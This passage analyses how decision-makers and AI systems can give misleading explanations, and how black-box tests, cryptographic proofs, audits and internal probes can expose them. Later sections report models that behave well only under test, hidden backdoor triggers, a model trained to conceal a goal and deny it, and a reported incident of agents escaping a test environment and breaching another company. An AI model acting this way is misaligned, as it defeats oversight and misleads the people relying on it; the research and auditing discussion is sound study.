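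Defenders can reply that an evaluator who can't observe intentions can still compare a statement with the decision it describes. Tarsney adds that a persuasive system can be dangerous whatever happens inside it. There may also be no human who intended to mislead. If a political campaign uses a language model to write individual messages to voters, some may be misleading without anyone on the staff knowing. Even without AI, it can be hard to tell who intended to deceive. If an honest clerk reads applicants a false manual written by a manager, a statement-based test would catch the false claim without establishing who knew what.

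This is a good reason to check statements first, but it doesn't show that "deceptive" is the right word for the false ones. An evaluator could just as well call them inaccurate. The reply also depends on rules being easier to observe than intentions, which is often true of people but less obviously true of software. If intention depends on what a system would say in other circumstances, an evaluator can test for it by telling a model that the applicant has already promised not to complain and checking whether its explanation changes. This test would not be conclusive, because the model might not believe the promise. Ward and colleagues' definition also concerns which policy an agent would have chosen, so a strict test might require retraining the model under different conditions.

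Misleading truths seem a more serious problem for the statement-based definition than honest mistakes. At worst, the definition unfairly labels an honest mistake as deceptive, and the statement needs correcting anyway. But a bank that knows how evaluators will judge its letters can choose true sentences that leave applicants with the same false belief that a lie would. Evaluators could prevent this by treating what a reasonable reader would infer from a letter as part of what it implies, as the FTC does with advertisements. They would then need evidence about how people read such letters, so the definition would no longer be independent of the listener.

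## Choosing the rule case by case, and the false explanations that follow

A decision-maker who chooses a rule separately for each case can sincerely name the rule she chose and still misdescribe the rule she follows. Abramowitz and Mattei trace this to a conflict between using a standard to make decisions and using the same standard to judge them, which they call the *decision-evaluation paradox*.

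### How obeying a standard can violate it

The paradox is easiest to see with a *forcing* axiom, which leaves exactly one acceptable outcome for every profile. The term comes from *Voting by Axioms* (Schmidtlein and Endriss, 2023), which uses it for properties of voting rules. Abramowitz and Mattei extend it to axioms of every class. Someone with a forcing axiom knows in advance which outcome to choose for each profile, so obeying the axiom looks easy.

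In the model with two profiles and two outcomes, f1 always gives y1 and f4 always gives y2, while f2 gives y1 for x1 and y2 for x2. Suppose a decision-maker's axiom accepts only (x1, f1, y1) and (x2, f4, y2). This is what happens when she follows it:

1. She removes the rules from the acceptable decisions, which leaves the pairs (x1, y1) and (x2, y2).
2. Each profile appears in exactly one pair, so the pairs tell her what to do in every possible case.
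3. A complete list of this kind is itself a rule, and this one is f2. Abramowitz and Mattei call it the *implied rule* of the axiom.

Her decisions are therefore (x1, f2, y1) and (x2, f2, y2). Both reach the required outcome, but neither satisfies her axiom.

She might protest that she did use f1 for x1. But f1 would also have given y1 for x2, whereas she would have switched to f4 and given y2.

An ordinary wish can have the same structure. Suppose an inspector awards a quality seal to restaurants (x1) and cafés (x2). She wants every applicant to get the seal, but she thinks an award is worthless if the rule behind it refuses nobody. When a restaurant applies, she uses the rule "only restaurants qualify", and when a café applies, she uses "only cafés qualify". Each award seems to meet her standard, but her actual rule is to give the seal to everyone, which she considers worthless. Her standard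 depends on the rule and the outcome, so it is caudal.

In the small model, 36 of the 256 axioms are forcing. The implied rule satisfies the axiom on both profiles for 16 of them, on only one profile for another 16, and on neither profile for the remaining four.

The paradox requires that every profile have some acceptable decision but that no single rule be acceptable on all profiles. Without the first condition, the decision-maker could not start. Without the second, some rule would give the required outcome for every profile, so it would be the implied rule and she could follow it without trouble. Abramowitz and Mattei extend the point to axioms that allow several outcomes for a profile. These give the decision-maker more freedom, but if no rule is acceptable on every profile, whichever one she ends up following will violate the axiom on at least one profile.

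Blackbox axioms cannot produce the paradox because, if each profile has an acceptable outcome, a rule that always picks one of these obeys the axiom everywhere. Procedural axioms cannot produce it either, because a rule that is acceptable for one profile is acceptable for all. Only caudal and exigent axioms can produce the paradox, and not all of them do.

Abramowitz and Mattei's more realistic example is the instruction to use the Copeland rule if there is a Condorcet winner and the Borda rule otherwise. Anyone who follows it is using Black's rule. The organisers of the five-voter election could therefore have checked for a Condorcet winner, found none, added up the Borda points, and announced in good faith that they had used the Borda rule. A voter who insists on the Borda rule would have been just as wrong to be satisfied.

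### Trying to satisfy two people out of three

The same thing can happen when a decision-maker has no axiom of her own and only wants to please as many people as possible. An example in Abramowitz and Mattei's revised paper involves three people, here called Ann, Ben and Cora. Ann accepts any decision that leads from x1 to y1 or from x2 to y2, Ben requires f1, and Cora requires f4.

| Rule | Satisfied if the profile is x1 | Satisfied if the profile is x2 |
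|---|---|---|
| f1 | Ann and Ben | Ben |
| f2 | Ann | Ann |
| f3 | Nobody | Nobody |
| f4 | Cora | Ann and Cora |

If the decision-maker picks the best rule for each profile, she picks f1 for x1 and f4 for x2. The rule she follows is then f2, which satisfies only Ann, although she seems to satisfy two people out of three every time.

She would have done better by sticking to f1 or f4, since either rule satisfies 1.5 people on average if both profiles are equally likely. If she tells Ben after x1 that she used f1, her statement is counterfactually deceptive and material to him, even if she believes it.

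Her claim would be true if her choice of rule had not depended on the profile. A committee that chooses f1 before it opens the ballots, and would have kept it whatever they contained, has used f1. Its claim to have used f1 stays true even if it switches to f4 the following year.

Dietrich's *How to reach legitimate decisions when the procedure is controversial* (2005) proposes a method that also uses each person's preferred rule. Each person submits a ballot and names the rule they consider right. The group then applies every named rule to all the ballots and chooses the outcome for which the most people named a rule that produces it.

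In Dietrich's example, 30 people elect one of four candidates. Ten of them favour plurality voting, ten the Borda count and ten the Hare system. Candidate 1 wins under plurality voting, and candidate 2 wins under the other two. Candidate 2 is therefore elected, because 20 people favour a procedure that selects candidate 2 and 10 favour one that selects candidate 1.

If 14 people favoured plurality voting and eight favoured each of the other two procedures, candidate 2 would still win, by 16 to 14. If the group had instead chosen a procedure by plurality vote, it would have used plurality voting and elected candidate 1, and 14 people would have got the procedure they wanted. Under Dietrich's method, 16 people get the outcome that their procedure gives, but the group uses none of the three procedures. It elects whoever wins under at least two of them, or the plurality winner if all three give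 different winners.

In the model's terms, Dietrich turns procedural standards into blackbox ones. "Use the Borda count" becomes "the Borda winner must win". In the three-person example, with f2 in place of Ann's list of pairs, his method still gives y1 for x1 and y2 for x2. But the count of two out of three is now accurate, because it only measures how many people get the outcome their rule would have given.

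Dietrich openly counts a person's procedural judgment as respected if the group reaches the right outcome, whether or not it applied that person's procedure. He concedes that this may leave out other procedural concerns. A referee had pointed out that a group of democrats might object to a benevolent dictator who always did what the majority wanted. Abramowitz and Mattei's model doesn't capture that objection either, since the dictator's rule would count as majority rule under their model. So the method itself involves no falsehood unless someone tells the supporters of the Borda count that the group used it.

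### Ranking principles instead of choosing a rule

Schmidtlein and Endriss observe that no voting rule has all the properties people want. They therefore let a group rank sets of principles from best to worst, developing a suggestion by Boixel and Endriss (2020) in *Automated Justification of Collective Decisions via Constraint Solving*. For each election, the group looks for the highest-ranked set that forces an outcome given the ballots cast, meaning that every voting rule that satisfies the principles in the set would give that outcome.

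For example, a group might put the Condorcet principle at the top, so that a Condorcet winner must win if there is one. Below it, the group puts four principles that, by a theorem of H. Peyton Young, only the Borda rule satisfies:

- *Neutrality:* the rule treats all candidates alike.
- *Faithfulness:* if only one person votes, her first choice wins.
- *Cancellation:* if every head-to-head contest is a tie, all candidates win.
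- *Reinforcement:* if two separate groups of voters would elect the same candidate, they must also elect that candidate when they vote together. (With ties, the candidates who win in both groups must win.)

The Condorcet principle settles every election that has a Condorcet winner, and the other four principles settle the rest, so the group is again using Black's rule. Schmidtlein and Endriss call this the *induced* voting rule. It has the same role as Abramowitz and Mattei's implied rule.

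The trouble is that Black's rule violates reinforcement. Here is an example with two districts:

| | North, 10 voters | South, 3 voters | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballots | 4 a-b-c, 4 b-c-a, 2 c-a-b | 2 b-a-c, 1 a-b-c | All 13 |
| a against b | a wins 6–4 | b wins 2–1 | a wins 7–6 |
| b against c | b wins 8–2 | b wins 3–0 | b wins 11–2 |
| a against c | c wins 6–4 | a wins 3–0 | a wins 7–6 |
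| Condorcet winner | None | b | a |
| Principles that settle it | The Borda rule's four | Condorcet | Condorcet |
| Elected | b | b | a |

In the North, the ten voters give b 12 Borda points, a 10 and c 8, so the four principles require b to win. The voters may hear that reinforcement helped decide their election. They could then reasonably conclude that b would still have won with three more voters who, on their own, would also have elected b. The last column shows that this is false.

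Schmidtlein and Endriss acknowledge that a principle can help settle individual elections even if the overall method does not satisfy it. They prove that this cannot happen with *intraprofile* principles, which restrict the outcome for one profile at a time, provided the principle belongs to the deciding set in every election. The Condorcet and Pareto principles are intraprofile. In Abramowitz and Mattei's terms they are blackbox standards, so the result is consistent with the immunity of blackbox axioms. The result does not cover reinforcement, which connects the outcomes of three elections.

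Their example of the danger uses anonymity, the principle that swapping ballots between voters makes no difference, and it doesn't seem to work. They suggest that one set of principles containing anonymity might decide an election, while another set containing it gives a different result after such a swap. But any set that contains anonymity and settles the original election also settles the swapped one in the same way, so the highest-ranked such set would be the same for both. Reinforcement is a better example.

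A group that votes by axioms can describe its method truthfully by publishing its ranking of the axioms. If it reports only the axioms that decided the latest election, members may think the method always satisfies them.

### A different explanation for each listener

So far the decision-maker has given one explanation per decision. If people disagree about which standards matter, she may be tempted to give each person a separate explanation. The 2025 version of Abramowitz and Mattei's paper uses Arrow's theorem in an example of how far she could take this.

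The theorem is about rules that combine the voters' rankings of the candidates into one overall ranking. It involves three conditions:

- *Weak Pareto:* if every voter ranks a above b, so does the overall ranking.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives:* the order of a and b in the overall ranking depends only on how each voter ranks those two.
- *Non-dictatorship:* there is no voter whose preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.

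Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more candidates, no rule satisfies all three conditions. A rule can satisfy any two of them.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cora now rank three candidates. Ann submits a-b-c, Ben b-c-a and Cora c-a-b, and the organisers announce the overall ranking a-b-c. Three listeners each care about a different pair of conditions. For each of them, there is a rule that respects the pair and gives this result:

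| What the listener requires | A rule that satisfies it and gives a-b-c | Condition the rule violates |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto and independence | Copy Ann's ranking | Non-dictatorship |
| Independence and non-dictatorship | Always list the candidates alphabetically | Pareto |
| Non-dictatorship and Pareto | Rank by Borda points, with ties in alphabetical order | Independence |

The Borda explanation works because each candidate has three points. The organisers can therefore tell every listener that the rule respected her two conditions, and nobody can disprove this claim from the ballots and the result.

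Abramowitz and Mattei state that every profile has at least one outcome for which three such rules exist. Ann's ranking is always such an outcome. A rule that copies Ann's ranking satisfies Pareto and independence. A rule that gives this particular ranking whatever the ballots satisfies independence and non-dictatorship. A rule that gives Ann's ranking on these exact ballots and ranks by Borda points on all others satisfies Pareto and non-dictatorship. Ann could therefore dictate every result for years, while the organisers explained each one to an opponent of dictatorship by citing a rule that has no dictator.

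At most one of the three listeners can be right. Every result respects Pareto, because at least one of the rules that would have produced it satisfies Pareto. If the organisers work this way on all profiles, their real rule therefore satisfies Pareto too, and by Arrow's theorem it must violate independence or non-dictatorship. The listener who requires both is wrong. The other two can't both be right, since one requires independence and the other requires non-dictatorship.

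Abramowitz and Mattei warn that explanations like these can give the appearance of consensus among people with different values. They add that an AI system able to generate such explanations could falsely appear to share the values of everyone it deals with.

### What would expose the false explanations

The most direct remedy is to audit the rule. There is only one real rule, so an auditor who obtains it can compare it with everything the organisers have told people. This is much harder for an auditor who can only observe results.

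Listeners can also compare what they have heard, without access to the rule. In the Arrow example, any two of the three assurances together cover all three conditions, so two listeners who know the theorem can tell that at least one of them has heard something false, though not which one. This only works if they talk to each other or the organisers publish all the explanations. An automated system that explains each decision privately makes such comparisons less likely.

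Tailoring an explanation is not deceptive in itself. One automated decision can have many technically correct explanations, as Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou discuss in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*. They took a refused application from an Australian credit dataset and compared various methods' explanations of what would have changed the result. The explanations varied widely, and any feature of the application could be included by switching methods.

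A bank can exploit this choice to hide discrimination, but all the explanations it gives can be true of the same rule. Applicants who compared their explanations would then find no contradiction, though they might notice what the bank had left out. In the Arrow example, by contrast, no single rule fits all the explanations.

Even someone who hears only the explanations given to her can sometimes detect a false one by comparing a series of decisions. In the earlier example with f1 and f4, the decision-maker tells people that she used f1 for x1 and f4 for x2. Anyone who remembers the first explanation can work out that f1 would have given y1 for x2 as well. The decision-maker may reply that she has changed her rule. To test this, people can ask when she changed it and whether she would have done so if x1 had come up again.

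The required length of the series depends on the false claim. In *What's in an axiom?*, Endriss and Schmidtlein (2025) classify principles by the number of data points needed to infer a violation, which they call the principle's *dimensionality*. For neutrality it is two, because one election and a second with the candidates' names swapped are enough to reveal unequal treatment. Two elections can also reveal a violation of independence, if no voter changes how she ranks a and b relative to each other but the overall order of a and b changes.

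The claim that there is no dictator is much harder to refute. With three voters, three candidates and no tied ballots, there are 6³ = 216 profiles. Even if the result has matched Ann's ranking on 215 of them, the rule might depart from it on the last, and then she is not strictly a dictator. The condition is so weak that organisers could meet it and still let Ann decide almost every result.

### Whether a justification describes how people decided

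Organisers could object that they never claimed to have used any of these rules, only that the result agrees with principles their listeners accept. A judge may reach a verdict by instinct and then give good reasons for it, and those reasons can be worth hearing even if they don't describe how she decided.

Boixel and Endriss have worked out what such a claim could mean. For them, a set of principles justifies an outcome for certain ballots if at least one voting rule satisfies the principles and every such rule gives that outcome. They also require a step-by-step argument from particular applications of the principles, with no unnecessary steps.

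For example, suppose one voter ranks the candidates a-b-c and another ranks them b-a-c. By the Pareto principle, c can't win, because both voters prefer a. Anonymity and neutrality then imply that a and b either both win or both lose, since swapping the two voters and swapping a with b leaves the ballots unchanged. Somebody has to win, so a and b tie.

Requiring that *every* rule give the outcome is much stronger than requiring that *some* rule give it, which was all the organisers needed in the Arrow example. Copying Ann's ranking satisfies Pareto and independence, but so does copying Ben's, which gives b-c-a. Listing the candidates in reverse alphabetical order, or breaking the Borda tie that way, would also have changed the result without violating the relevant pair of conditions. None of the three explanations is a justification in Boixel and Endriss's sense, so the objection can't be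 used to defend them.

Boixel and Endriss prove that the same set of principles can't justify two different outcomes for the same ballots. But different sets can, so someone who is allowed to choose the principles after seeing the result has some freedom. Their experiments suggest that this freedom is small in simple elections. Three voters and three candidates give 216 possible profiles, of which 204 have a Condorcet winner. Using seven common principles, they couldn't justify any other result for those 204 profiles. But they could justify the Condorcet winner without using the Condorcet principle in 168 of them, so organisers would often have a choice of arguments for the same result. Larger elections or a longer list of principles might allow more freedom.

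Sometimes the real rule gives a result that the method can't justify. In 18 of the 204 profiles, the Borda rule declares a tie between the Condorcet winner and another candidate, and Boixel and Endriss found no justification for any of these ties. This limit is useful because a method that could justify every result wouldn't help distinguish good results from bad ones.

Even a valid justification can mislead people about which rule was used. Every rule with the Borda rule's four properties elects b in the northern district, but the district did not use such a rule. The step-by-step arguments make it easy to think it did, because they often refer to elections that never took place. In one of Boixel and Endriss's examples, two voters rank the candidates a-b-c and a third ranks them c-b-a. The argument for a first considers an election with only one of the a-b-c voters, whose first choice should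 win. An election with only the other two should end in a three-way tie, because their preferences are opposite. Reinforcement then makes a the winner when all three vote.

These are statements about what *should* happen in the smaller elections. A listener who takes "should" to mean "would have" will hear them as claims about what the actual rule would have chosen, and those claims may be false. This mistake is less likely if the argument uses only principles such as Pareto or Condorcet, since these don't refer to other elections.

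The wording can keep the two kinds of claim apart. These are some things the organisers in the North could say:

| Wording | What it implies about the rule | Is it accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| "Every rule that satisfies these four principles elects b on these ballots" | Nothing | Yes |
| "b won because our rule satisfies these four principles" | The organisers used the Borda rule | No |
| "This result respects the four principles" | Unclear, since reinforcement applies to several elections at once | Depends on the reading |
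| "We used Black's rule, and on these ballots the four principles also require b" | The organisers used Black's rule | Yes |

The version that names Black's rule is the safest. The one about "every rule" is accurate, but a voter who has asked how the organisers decided will probably take it as an answer to her question. It would then be true but misleading, and a purely statement-based definition misses such cases. Boixel and Endriss describe a justification as an account of why an outcome "has been or should be selected", which covers both the factual and the normative question. Endriss keeps to the normative question in *Automated justification of collective decisions* (2022), where he announces an online system that explains why people should accept an outcome.

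Boixel and Endriss's main use for justifications avoids the problem. They imagine a professional society whose statutes prescribe a voting rule that many delegates don't fully understand or trust. An election committee applies the rule and publishes the anonymised ballots, so anyone can verify the result. It then adds a justification, perhaps based on principles more convincing than those behind the rule, or several justifications for different audiences. Individualising the explanations in this way doesn't deceive the delegates, because they already know which rule was used and each argument is valid for the published ballots.

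They also imagine colleagues who discuss a business strategy and use justifications to compare proposals before deciding unanimously. These justifications are openly part of the discussion, and nobody presents them as describing a voting rule.

The distinction will matter more as justifications become easier to produce. Boixel and Endriss's first program needed between 5 and 30 minutes to find all the minimal justifications for one outcome with three voters and three candidates. *A Graph-Based Algorithm for the Automated Justification of Collective Decisions* (Nardi, Boixel and Endriss, 2022) describes a later algorithm as efficient enough for decisions of practical interest. An organisation could use such a program to find the valid argument each member is most likely to accept. A member who cares only about the outcome is no worse off, but one who requires a particular rule still has to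 ask which rule the organisation used, because she can't learn that from a justification of the result.

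## What can be learned from inputs and outputs alone

A member who wants to know which rule an organisation used might try to work it out from the organisation's decisions. Regulators and researchers do much the same in *black-box evaluation*, where they send inputs to software and record the outputs. This method has three limits that are easy to confuse. One profile-outcome pair is not enough to identify the rule. Any incomplete set of pairs is consistent with more than one rule. Even a complete set does not show which standard someone had in mind when choosing the outcomes.

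### One pair, many pairs and all pairs

Suppose a bank's loan form has ten yes-or-no questions. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible applications, and the bank can approve or refuse each, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules. An applicant who knows only her own result can eliminate half of these. Asking for a reason doesn't help, because the operator of a remote service can always give an explanation that fits a single decision and hides the real reason. One good answer from a language model, even with a convincing explanation, is therefore weak evidence about how the model would answer anything else.

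An auditor who submits 1,000 different applications learns much more, but 24 applications remain untested. Each could be decided either way, so 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 rules still fit her results. Even after 1,023 tests, two rules would remain. Similarly, a model that reproduces every example in its training data may follow any of the rules that fit those examples, and those rules can differ on all other inputs.

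After 1,024 tests the table is complete and only one rule fits it. This also settles the procedural questions, such as whether the bank treats men and women equally. But nobody can compile such a table for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 items.

One limit would remain even with a complete table. Abramowitz and Mattei observe in their 2025 version that supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples of inputs paired with the correct outputs, cannot distinguish between extensionally equivalent axioms, even if the examples cover every profile. In the town with two residents, the full set of examples would be "a park if both want a park, a car park if both want a car park". The people who wrote the examples would have written the same ones whether they required a Pareto-optimal outcome or a Pareto-efficient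 rule.

This is harmless if the model only makes the town's decisions, since the rule it learns, f2, satisfies both standards. It is a problem if somebody uses the model to judge other towns, because the two standards give different verdicts on a town that would have built a park whatever its residents wanted, and the examples don't show which verdict the model should give.

The trainers would have to label whole decisions, including the rule, to teach it the difference. In this small case, labels for the four decisions with a Pareto-optimal outcome are enough to single out one of the nine extensionally equivalent axioms.

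Many developers train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers. A rater who sees only the prompt and the answer cannot object to the rule that produced the answer. Abramowitz and Mattei warn that such restricted feedback may not capture everything people care about, but add that free-form feedback is harder to interpret.

### What a sample of tests can show

Counting the remaining rules understates how much testing reveals. Suppose the auditor's 1,000 applications form 500 pairs that differ only in the applicant's sex, and the bank gives both members of every pair the same answer. Twelve pairs remain untested. Of the 16.8 million rules that still fit, only 2¹² = 4,096 also treat the sexes equally in those twelve pairs. But banks don't choose their rules at random from all possible tables, so this small share doesn't make it almost certain that the bank discriminates.

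The auditor can avoid guessing which rules are likely by drawing her tests at random. Suppose a fraction p of applications would lead to a violation of her standard. The chance that n independent tests all miss these applications is (1 − p)ⁿ. If we set this to 5% and solve for p, we get roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this formula to surgeons for samples of more than 30. If a surgeon has performed an operation 100 times without a certain complication, the risk could still be as high as 3%.

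After 1,000 random tests without a violation, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is at most 0.3%. This means that if the rate were higher, the probability of 1,000 clean tests would be below 5%. If each of the 1,024 possible applications is equally likely to be drawn, a rate of 0.3% amounts to three applications. Because some applications are drawn more than once, she has seen only about 640 different ones, and about 2³⁸⁵ rules still fit the results. She can't tell which of these rules the bank uses, but she has good evidence that violations are rare.

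This only holds for inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose tests included little snow and whose owner lives where it snows constantly. Suppose a system always fails in one kind of situation and only there, and this situation makes up one in 10,000 tests but half of real use. An evaluator who runs 1,000 tests has a 90% chance of never encountering it, and would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of encountering it at least once. Srivastava's theorem implies that any method of estimating the failure rate in real use from 1,000 such tests will be wrong by at least 11 percentage points on average for some systems.

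An evaluator who can choose her inputs is in a better position, because she can test the car in snow once she thinks of it. Srivastava's limit for such evaluators is much weaker. But the gap between tests and real use is large again if the bad behaviour depends on something like a secret key. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an evaluator without the key cannot find the trigger in any practical amount of time.

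Some language models can also recognise when they are being tested. In the formal model, the signs of a test are part of the profile because they affect the outcome. A language model that behaves well only in tests is therefore following a single rule, and the evaluator keeps sampling from the part of its table where those signs are present.

### What two applications can refute

Outside testing works best for blackbox axioms. If the auditor requires the bank to approve everyone who has a steady job and no debts, each test she runs on such an applicant shows definitively whether the bank's program obeyed the rule in that case, and knowing the program's internals would not change the result.

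Testing can also refute claims about the rule, often with little work. For example, the bank might claim that two applications that differ only in sex always get the same answer. If an auditor submits two such applications at the same time, and the bank approves the man and refuses the woman, the claim is false whatever the bank would do with the other 1,022 applications. If the program involves chance, the auditor needs to submit each application many times and compare the approval rates.

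Confirming the claim is much harder. There are 512 pairs of applications that differ only in sex. Even if 511 pairs get matching decisions, four rules remain possible, and two of them treat the last two applications differently, so the decision still isn't transparent to a person who requires strictly equal treatment. But she may accept rare exceptions, and if 300 randomly drawn pairs match, she can be 95% confident that the bank treats the two applications differently in fewer than 1% of pairs.

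Many standards of fairness concern averages, which are even easier to test from outside. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much information each one had. One task was to estimate the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, using 1,650 small classifiers with predictions between 0 and 1. For all but the smallest auditing networks, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Giving the auditors access to the classifier's internal values cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense, because the quantity is a difference between two averages of outputs.

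Choosing queries carefully can further reduce the number needed. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) describes BAFA, a method for auditing language models that chooses queries using a second model trained to imitate the audited one. In tests on hate-speech detection and on guessing people's professions, BAFA needed about a tenth as many queries as methods based on sampling.

There is thus a good case for black-box evaluation even where better access is possible. It's cheap, and an outsider who can submit inputs doesn't need the developer's cooperation. It also directly measures what the system does to people, whereas a prediction based on a model's internals still has to be checked against its behaviour. Someone who accepts a blackbox axiom would consider black-box evaluation at least as good as methods that examine internals.

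A tester must assume that the system she tests is the one that decides real cases. A bank that recognises an auditor's applications could send them to a fairer program. Goyal and colleagues studied a related trick, in which a developer answers a query with the classifier's response to a different input. They measured how often an auditor rated a manipulated response as more suspicious than an honest one, so guessing would score 0.50. Auditors with access only to the final yes-or-no prediction scored about 0.50, however many queries they made. Access to the classifier's raw score raised their result by 0.08 on average, and access to its internal layers raised it by about another 0.11 in total.

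### Publishing or fixing the rule beforehand

Several measures could supply what outside tests leave out. They differ in which standards they make checkable, and for whom:

| Measure | Standards it makes checkable | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Tests from outside | Blackbox axioms, case by case; violations of some procedural axioms | Queries |
| Publishing the rule | All classes, if the published rule is the real one and people can analyse it | Loss of trade secrets; applicants can tailor their answers |
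| Fixing a secret rule beforehand and proving that each outcome came from it | "Use the rule fixed beforehand"; other axioms about the rule only with further proofs | Computing time, especially for large models |
| Giving an auditor access to the model | All classes in principle, but only for the auditor | Risk to confidential information; the auditor's time |
| Reading a model's internal representations | Standards about steps inside the model, if the outcome includes a record of them | Access to the internals; labelled examples; errors in unfamiliar cases |

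The simplest method is for the bank to publish its rule. Each applicant can then apply the rule to her own file, and if even one result differs from the bank's decision, the bank departed from the rule. If 3,000 randomly chosen applicants do this and find no mismatch, the bank has probably departed from the published rule in fewer than 0.1% of its decisions. An applicant who requires f2 can also see whether the published rule is f2. But the bank has reasons to refuse, since competitors could copy its formula and applicants could learn which answers to give.

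Joshua Kroll and co-authors developed a way to bind an institution to a rule while keeping the rule secret. Their blog post *accountable algorithms* (2016) gives the goal as *procedural regularity*, which means that an institution announces a rule in advance and applies it consistently in all cases. *Accountable Algorithms*, the abstract of a talk on this approach, describes a protocol in which the institution commits to a policy and then proves that it followed that policy.

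A bank could use such a protocol as follows:

1. The bank turns its program into a short digital fingerprint, called a *commitment*, and publishes it. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the program, but the bank can no longer swap the program for another without losing the match.
2. The bank runs the program on an application.
3. Along with the result, it sends a *zero-knowledge proof*. This convinces the applicant that the committed program gives this result for her application, without revealing how the program works.

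This would prevent much of the trouble with choosing a rule case by case. The organisers of an election, for example, would have to commit to a voting rule before they saw the ballots. An applicant who requires the bank to use whatever rule it fixed in January can check from the proof that it did. If she requires the bank to use f2, she still can't tell whether the decision was acceptable, because she doesn't know which rule the fingerprint was made from.

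Further proofs could narrow this down. If the bank tells her that she would have got the loan with a steady job, it could run the committed program on her application with only that answer changed, and prove the result. The proof would confirm the counterfactual without revealing the rest of the rule. The bank could also prove that the committed program never receives the answer about the applicant's sex. That would establish equal treatment for all 512 pairs, whereas 511 tests with matching results would still leave one pair unchecked.

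None of this covers what happens outside the program. An employee may override its result, or the bank may attach a letter with a false reason. The proof shows that the program refused the application, but not whether the reason in the letter is true.

### What cryptographic proofs cost

How hard a proof is to produce depends mainly on the size of the program. It should be fairly easy for a scoring formula with ten inputs, but it is harder for a language model. Users of language models would still like such proofs because, as Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) point out in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a provider could advertise one model and quietly run a smaller one.

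Proofs are slow because they use arithmetic that AI chips aren't built for and must account for every intermediate value in the computation. In measurements by *zkComposer* (2026), an existing system, zkGPT, took 147.7 seconds to prove a response of 64 tokens, the words and word fragments that language models produce. The model generated the response in less than a tenth of a second, so the proof took about 1,560 times as long.

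Published estimates of how long it takes to prove a long answer differ widely. *DiFR* (2025) quotes a calculation that proving 2,000 tokens from a model with 13 billion parameters would take about 18 days, assuming a separate proof of 803 seconds for every token. Xia and colleagues report that newer systems prove a whole generated text at once. The system they cite proves 86 to 174 tokens a minute, or roughly 12 to 23 minutes for 2,000 tokens, but with models of only 124 and 270 million parameters. They also list a vendor's claim of 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion parameters. That speed would remove most of the objection that proofs take too long, but the claim comes from a company blog post without peer review.

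A provider can save time by proving less. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a method that takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit to all the values in a run of the model, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof by an older system. The provider then reveals only the values along a path through the network. The proof is larger, at 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes, and it reveals some of the model's weights, which the full proof would hide.

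Other methods avoid such proofs. Xia and colleagues mention secure hardware, which is fast but requires people to trust the chip's manufacturer. Several providers can also run the same computation and settle any disagreement, which works if at least one is honest. Statistical fingerprints of a model's internal values take little computation but offer weaker guarantees.

*Beyond Training* (2026) examined four vendors, none of which had adopted cryptographic proofs by September 2026. It puts the overhead for the largest models orders of magnitude above what would be commercially viable. For now, the method seems better suited to credit scores and election counts than to chatbots.

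### Giving auditors access

An auditor with the program and the applicant's file has everything that determines the decision. If the program is short, she can check axioms of every class. If it is a large neural network, she may be unable to work out what it does with most inputs, so she will still have to run tests. Even then, unlike an outsider, she knows that she is testing the right system and can run queries that nobody can limit or recognise as hers.

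Companies resist this because it could expose trade secrets and personal data. Goyal and colleagues note that even with ordinary query access, outsiders have extracted training data and trained cheaper copies of models. They suggest that auditors and companies could bargain over several resources together, for example by agreeing on more queries when access to the internals is ruled out. Their results support this for average differences between groups, but for manipulated answers, no number of queries made up for the missing access.

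The company can attach so many conditions to access that the access loses much of its value. In July 2026, OpenAI's autonomous agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only external investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their seven questions were agreed in advance, they could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

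The applicant has to take the auditor's findings on trust. This is still better than trusting the bank's own statement if the auditor has no stake in the result.

### Reading a model's internal representations

In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), the Deception Team at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, argues for looking inside the model. Its main argument is that strategic deception requires the model to keep track of the truth it is hiding. If so, a *probe*, a small program trained on the values the model computes internally, may be able to detect that tracking.

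The team trained a model to use the word "incidentally" in every answer about physics and to deny having this goal. When another language model questioned it, the denials were convincing unless the questions included a password. FAR.AI takes this as evidence that outputs may contain no trace of a hidden goal. But the example shows only that asking the model about its goals is unreliable. An evaluator who collected a hundred answers about physics and counted how often each word appeared would find the pattern without any probe. The argument is stronger for goals that rarely affect behaviour. FAR.AI also cites an experiment by Anthropic in which investigators who could only query a model failed to find its hidden objective. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with access to the weights and training data succeeded.

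Probes do well on the kind of lie they were trained on. Goyal and colleagues trained probes on four language models that had been told to lie about simple facts, and measured how often the probes rated a lie as more suspicious than an honest reply. With 3,000 examples but only the text and the model's word probabilities, the probes scored 0.90 on average. With one internal layer, they scored 0.92 from just 100 examples and 0.98 from 3,000.

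Results were much worse on other kinds of lie. With full access and all the examples, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new test, models gave a different answer from their usual one because the question suggested a harmful purpose. Two of the probes did no better than guessing on this test, and more access sometimes made them worse. A likely reason is that they had partly learned to recognise the instruction to lie. FAR.AI names poor generalisation as a limitation and says that a simple probe can miss information the model represents in a more complicated way. It is less worried about models learning to hide from probes, which it thinks is harder than learning to fool a monitor that reads only their outputs.

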